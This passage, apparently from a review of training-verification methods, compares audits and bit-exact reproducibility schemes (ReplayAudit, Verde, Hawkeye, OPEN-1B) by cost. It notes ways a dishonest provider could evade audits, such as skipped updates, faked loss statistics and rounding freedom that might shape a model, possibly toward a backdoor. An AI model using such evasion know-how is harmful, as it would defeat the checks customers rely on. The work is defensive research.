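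Checking unusual-looking blocks more often helps against some kinds of cheating. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) ranked training steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then checked the most unusual steps more often, with enough checks to give at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step. The ranking cut the audit time by 49% when a provider had quadrupled the learning rate at five of 100 steps, and by 67% when it had done so at ten. But when the provider skipped five updates, none of them ranked as unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with random choice. The provider also reports the loss and weight changes used in the ranking, and can make them look ordinary.

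### Removing the tolerance

If the trainer and the auditor could compute exactly the same bits, the auditor could go back to comparing hashes. Srivastava and colleagues got matching bits in 2024 by training in 64-bit floating point and rounding the result of each layer to float32. Most differences between GPUs are far beyond the digits that float32 keeps, so the rounding removes them. Occasionally, two GPUs get results on opposite sides of the midpoint between neighbouring float32 numbers and round them in different directions. The trainer therefore logs the rounding directions, and the auditor copies them in the close cases.

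The method gave identical weights on three types of GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), both for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and for a GPT-2 with 117 million weights fine-tuned on Shakespeare. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can compare hashes of earlier checkpoints to find where the runs first diverged. An auditor who repeats the whole run doesn't need to sample blocks, because even one altered weight changes the hash.

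Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for ResNet-50, although the auditor used only about 20 to 25 of its entries per step.

The log leaves the trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could choose which way each close case rounds, so *n* close cases allow up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that nobody could plant a chosen backdoor this way, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

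Since then, researchers have found ways to do without the log. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU, and in *Verde* they use it to settle disputes between two providers who trained the same model. As in TAO, the dispute narrows to a single operation, which a referee repeats. The customer gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but must pay for the training twice.

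*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lets the trainer use the GPU normally and reproduces the GPU's arithmetic on the auditor's CPU. To do this, the researchers worked out how NVIDIA's matrix units order and round their sums. Their program matched the GPU exactly in every test, but it covers only matrix multiplication, and the auditor has to know which GPU the trainer used.

Xia and colleagues took a simpler approach and required the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps in bfloat16, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the results matched bit for bit. But their audit still checks only a sample of the steps. If it checks 10 steps out of 200, it has a 5% chance of picking a single bad step.

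*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) applied exact replication to a whole training run. Anyone can repeat any training step of its 1.6-billion-weight model on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and get the same bits.

| Work | What makes the bits match | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | A log of rounding directions | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the log |
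| Arun and colleagues | A fixed order of additions | About 60% more time for a Llama model with one billion weights |
| Badash and colleagues | A CPU program that imitates the GPU | None |
| Xia and colleagues | The same type of GPU and software | 13% to 50% more time at 7 billion weights |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A fixed order of additions, random numbers and data across the whole cluster | 5 to 7 times the training time |

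The OPEN-1B run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and about 85,000 steps, too many for one person to repeat on a single machine. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. A change made at a single step could go unnoticed until those checks cover the whole run. After that, the hash of the final weights can serve as the reference for every later copy.
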